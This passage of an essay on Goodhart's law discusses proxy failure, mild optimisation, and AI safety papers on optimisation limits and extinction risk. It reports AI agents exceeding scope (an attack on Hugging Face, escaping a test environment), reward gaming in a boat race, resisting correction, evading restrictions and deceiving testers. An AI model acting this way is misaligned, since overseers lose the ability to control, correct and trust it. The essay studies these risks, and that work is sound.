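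The objection has limited force, because John and colleagues don't assume that the things being judged have goals. They argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when scores have consequences and some ways of raising the score don't serve the goal. They expect such ways to be more common in complex systems, though they say this hypothesis "remains to be rigorously tested". The case of the chemist with 10,000 batches meets both conditions, because she keeps only the top scorer, and a lucky reading raises a batch's score without making it purer. If nothing is trying to game her measure, she needn't worry about gaming, but she still faces regressional failure.

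### Strong selection separates the measure from the target

Some AI safety researchers argue that every choice relies on observations, which are never quite the thing we want, so most proposals for giving a powerful AI system human values will fail under enough optimisation pressure. Optimising more mildly reduces the resulting bias but doesn't remove it, and any correction for it may be wrong. These researchers also expect AI to improve too quickly for people to notice the damage and repair it.

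Critics reply that the same bias affects anyone buying apples, and the apple that looks best is still likely to be a good one. Suppose a machine could tell which of two options was better, but not how good either was. It would make no forecasts, so its results couldn't fall short of them. Yet it would make the same choices as a machine that had the same ranking and also made forecasts. The harm must therefore come from ranking the options wrongly, and a result that falls short of its forecast is not in itself a sign of that. This is a good reply to worries about the optimizer's curse, but not to worries about heavy-tailed errors or measures that leave out something important, because both can put a bad option at the top.

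Mild optimisation can also limit the harm a flawed measure does. A *quantilizer* is a proposed design for an AI system that starts from some ordinary pattern of behaviour, such as what a person might do, and picks at random from the best-scoring 1 per cent of those actions. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour leads to disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000, whatever is wrong with its measure.

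This mild method puts a firm upper limit on the damage, which the pessimists doubted any such method could do. But the limit weakens as the optimisation pressure rises, and it disappears for a system that picks from the best millionth of its options. The ordinary behaviour must also be fairly safe. Even then the risks add up, and over 10,000 independent choices the chance of at least one disaster could be as high as 63 per cent.

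Another suggestion is to accept a change only if it improves several different measures at once. The geometric mean used to score the AI safety agents is a looser version of this rule, and the agents' gains carried over to hidden benchmarks. The approach works less well when all the measures leave out the same thing.

John and colleagues distinguish between the risk of proxy failure and actual failure, a distinction the premise misses. They call the risk inherent because using a proxy to reward or select creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. Whether the proxy fails depends on what resists this pressure. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that raising one without the other is nearly impossible. Others inflate but remain informative, as when every student's grade rises and the best students still have the highest.

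The people or organisations that use a proxy may also come under pressure. In one of John and colleagues' examples, a company rewards its sales department for revenue, and the department rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make. The staff keep their calls short, so they make more calls and fewer sales. If revenue falls far enough, managers have to change the rule or the company will go bankrupt. The researchers call this a *proxy cascade*, because pressure at the top limits failure at every level below.

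They find something similar in animals. Many female birds and fish prefer redder males, and the colour can be a sign of health because it comes from certain pigments. Some male fish make a different red pigment that may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feathers whose structure makes the same amount of pigment look brighter. The females can't always tell the difference. But a female that chooses poor mates tends to have fewer surviving offspring, which limits how misleading the colour can become.

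Practical use can limit proxy failure in science, as bankruptcy does in markets. A manufacturer that relies on a false theory of semiconductors will soon have chips that don't work, whereas a false finding in social psychology may cause nobody any trouble for decades. If John and colleagues are right, proxy failure should last longer in fields where little depends on the results. But practical success is itself a proxy for truth. Navigators can find their way by the stars while treating the Earth as the centre of the universe. Likewise, markets may keep a company's internal measures in line with profit while the company pollutes a river.

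Finding a way round a measure can start an arms race if the measure's users respond by changing it. In pregnancy, for example, mothers' bodies once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was healthy. Embryos evolved to produce a similar hormone, mothers evolved to require more of it, and embryos now make enormous amounts. John and colleagues call this the *proxy treadmill* and think it makes both organisms and bureaucracies more complicated. Progress is still possible, though. They note that drug companies have repeatedly found ways round safety rules, yet medicines are far safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

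### Can good science solve the problem by itself?

A more optimistic argument holds that anything able to do science must already know how to deal with Goodhart's law. A scientist who compares many hypotheses and ignores the look-elsewhere effect will keep mistaking flukes for real effects. Scientific models also work only within limits. Chemists rarely calculate a reaction from the basic laws of particle physics, because the calculation would be far too long, so they use simpler models and have to know where those stop working. An AI system capable of original research would need to handle both problems. On this view, a system that optimised a bad measure without noticing would be too poor a scientist to be very dangerous.

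In the argument's method, the system subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimate before choosing. The multiple grows with the number of serious candidates. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, it is about 2 for 40 candidates and 4.4 for 200,000. Suppose one drug has an estimated benefit of 10 with a standard error of 1, and another has an estimated benefit of 14 with a standard error of 4. With 40 candidates, the corrected figures are 8 and 6, so the system picks the first drug. Where nobody has tested its models, the system assumes that things will probably go badly and avoids drastic action.

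The argument's weak point is the step from needing these habits to having them. Human scientists can do science, but about half the claims the SCORE project retested didn't replicate. The method also needs roughly correct standard errors, and errors that are not heavy-tailed.

The argument also assumes that the system is trying to find out what people want and act on it. Such a system would have good reason to study people's wishes before doing anything unusual. But statistical skill helps a system pursue any aim, including a high score. The OpenAI agent that knew its attack on Hugging Face was out of scope had already noticed the gap between the test and its purpose, so better statistics would not have stopped it.

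### Nobody can know the breaking point beforehand

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need to limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI because they can't know when optimisation will become harmful. It begins by arguing that in practice, training almost certainly doesn't produce a system that satisfies its stated objective, contrary to common belief. It gives three reasons: no model of limited size can represent the ideal solution exactly, the training data are only a sample of the world, and training stops before it finds the best available settings.

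The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. One AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Nobody can write down the true goal as a formula, so nobody can work out how large the gap between goal and proxy might become. Maier and colleagues therefore can't tell whether strong optimisation of a given system would help, do nothing or do harm. They call harm a "plausible default", because the gap can grow in any of the many directions the proxy ignores.

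This last step is weaker than the rest. The theorems they rely on cover particular distributions, as they acknowledge, and show that the result depends largely on whether the error or the target has the heavier tail. If we know neither tail, we don't know that the error's is heavier. The breaking point is also sometimes predictable, as Gao and colleagues' curves showed, but they could fit those curves only because they had a gold model to stand in for the truth.

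Even if the breaking point is unknown, a fixed limit may not be the best response. Suppose each unit of optimisation adds one unit of true value up to the breaking point and removes one after it, and the breaking point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The table compares the best fixed limit with monitoring, in which people keep optimising until they notice that true value is falling.

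| Policy | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Always stop at 50 | 25 |
| Monitor, and stop 5 units after the breaking point | 45 |
| Monitor, and stop 40 units after the breaking point | 10 |

Monitoring does better as long as people notice the decline within 25 units. So if the harm is easy to see and builds up slowly, not knowing the breaking point is no reason to prefer a limit.

The answer changes if passing the breaking point causes an immediate and permanent loss of 1,000 units. Monitoring is then useless, because the warning comes after the loss. The best fixed limit is zero, since the first unit of optimisation adds at most 1 and has a 1 per cent chance of causing the loss. If people knew that the breaking point was above 30, they could safely stop at 30. They wouldn't need to know exactly where it is, only some level below it. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule needs similar partial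 knowledge.

Maier and colleagues expect the loss to be permanent. They argue that staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so strong optimisation will favour AI systems that resist correction. Monitoring would then fail just when people needed it. Their case for a limit therefore depends much more on this prediction than on not knowing where the breaking point is. They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent. Either method requires some idea of how much optimisation is safe.

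In most of science, the damage is easier to reverse. Researchers can withdraw a false finding or stop using a bad statistic, although years of work may already have been wasted. Medicine is a mixed case, because researchers can stop a trial but can't reverse deaths that have already occurred. The arrhythmia trial limited the number of patients and monitored deaths among them.

People can also change the measure after noticing a failure. When an AI system passes a test of intelligence, such as playing chess, and sceptics ask for a different test, others often accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth thinks changing the test is often reasonable, because it was only a proxy and its faults became clear when a system passed it without general intelligence. But someone who changes the test after every result can never be shown to be wrong. The change is more convincing if the sceptics can say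 what was wrong with the old test and commit to the new one before seeing its results.

### Is this an old problem?

Several theories can fit the same evidence, a problem philosophers call *underdetermination*. Nelson Goodman gave a famous example. An object is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the second claim implies that any emerald nobody examines before 2100 is blue.

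Neth compares this with the difficulty of choosing a function to maximise. The philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel had developed formal systems for reasoning from evidence. Goodman objected that such a system gives sensible results only if its users first choose sensible basic terms, such as "green" rather than "grue". Carnap agreed, and said that a further theory would have to guide the choice. Neth sees a similar gap in decision theory, which recommends maximising a function but doesn't supply the right one. His comparison is about applying formal theories, and he doesn't claim that proxy failure is a form of underdetermination.

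Some proxies do seem to fail because more than one rule fits the available data. For small amounts of fertiliser, a straight line fitted the harvests almost as well as the true curve, and the two diverged only at amounts the farmer had never tried. Maier and colleagues describe the same problem in machine learning. A program trained to recognise insects in photographs may learn to recognise leaves instead, because most of the insects were sitting on leaves. Both rules fit the training pictures. In general, far more rules fit a finite set of data than are correct. If a rule must answer yes or no in 20 cases and we know the right answers to ten, 1,024 different rules fit everything we know.

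Underdetermination alone means that the evidence supports rival theories equally, so someone who takes it at face value will be undecided. Regressional failure is worse, because the evidence favours the wrong theory, as it does when a flexible curve overfits noisy data. Searching harder for a theory that fits makes regressional failure worse, but the green and grue theories fit equally well whether or not anybody has thought of them. Rewarding a measure can also change what people do, as when people farmed rats because Hanoi paid for the tails, whereas betting that emeralds are green does not affect their colour.

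The point that evidence never singles out one theory is therefore old, and science has progressed despite it. Goodhart's law adds that searching for high scores on a measure, and rewarding them, can turn this ambiguity into a bias. Holdouts, preregistration and corrections for the size of a search all address the bias, but they don't show what happens outside the range of the data. Finding that out takes new observations, such as looking at an emerald in 2100 or running a trial with ten sacks of fertiliser.

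### When nobody can safely run the test

Some observations would be too dangerous to make. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers a hypothesis it calls Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that almost any goal, if an AI system pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. Unless we are already confident that the hypothesis is false, we shouldn't test it by experiment. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the danger if there is one, so we are left with theoretical models.

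To find out which models could help, Kovarik and colleagues start with a simpler dispute. Alice has aimed a rocket at the Moon, and Bob argues that it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however accurate it is otherwise, but a cruder model with a moving Moon might. Each step of an argument therefore shows something a useful model has to include. Kovarik and colleagues apply this method to a common argument for the extinction hypothesis.

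| Step in the argument | What a model must include |
|---|---|
| People can't specify exactly what they value | Things like happiness and harm that consist of simpler parts, and are not just labels |
| An AI system with a wrong goal has reason to take its surroundings apart for resources | Surroundings in which almost anything can change or come apart |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | An outcome that represents human extinction |
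| A powerful system can get round restrictions | At least one way of doing so |

They illustrate the last step with a powerful robot whose owners have drawn a chalk circle around it and told it to stay inside. The robot might persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot from its own parts, rub out the chalk, or use a trick nobody foresaw. The boat-racing game fails as a model because its worst outcome is a crashed boat. By the same standard, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem can't settle the matter, because their model treats each valued feature as a basic quantity and has no restrictions for an agent to get around.

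A useful model must also be a serious attempt at describing reality. For a rigorous proof, experts would have to work out the best strategy for each goal, as they can in some forms of poker but not in the real world. Every requirement in the table makes those strategies harder to work out, so a model simple enough to analyse may leave out the danger. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that, if the danger exists, current scientific methods might not be able to detect it.

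This possibility is the most serious challenge to the idea that careful practice can contain proxy failure, because careful practice depends on checking a measure against something else. But they don't prove that every adequate model must be too complicated, and they accept that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments.

They also suggest dividing the question into parts and studying each with a simpler model. Engineers similarly estimate the risk that a dam will collapse by testing materials and small models instead of destroying a full-sized dam. Researchers can already study some parts of the extinction argument with existing AI. For example, the OpenAI agents that escaped from a closed test environment are evidence that AI systems can get round restrictions.

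Such evidence comes from systems much weaker than the ones the hypothesis describes. Using it to predict what an extremely powerful system would do is like using trials with up to one sack of fertiliser to predict the harvest from ten. Extremal failure could therefore affect the safety evidence itself, making powerful AI look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

Correcting the system's goal along the way may not solve the problem. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a system that people keep retraining with their feedback is, in effect, maximising human approval over the long run. Approval is another measure that the system could raise in unwanted ways.

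The hypothesis could also be true without mattering in practice, since it concerns unlimited optimisation, which may be impossible. Developers need to know how much optimisation is too much. They could increase it in small steps and test the system after each one, but this is safe only if signs of trouble appear while people can still respond, and a system that could deceive its testers might not show any.
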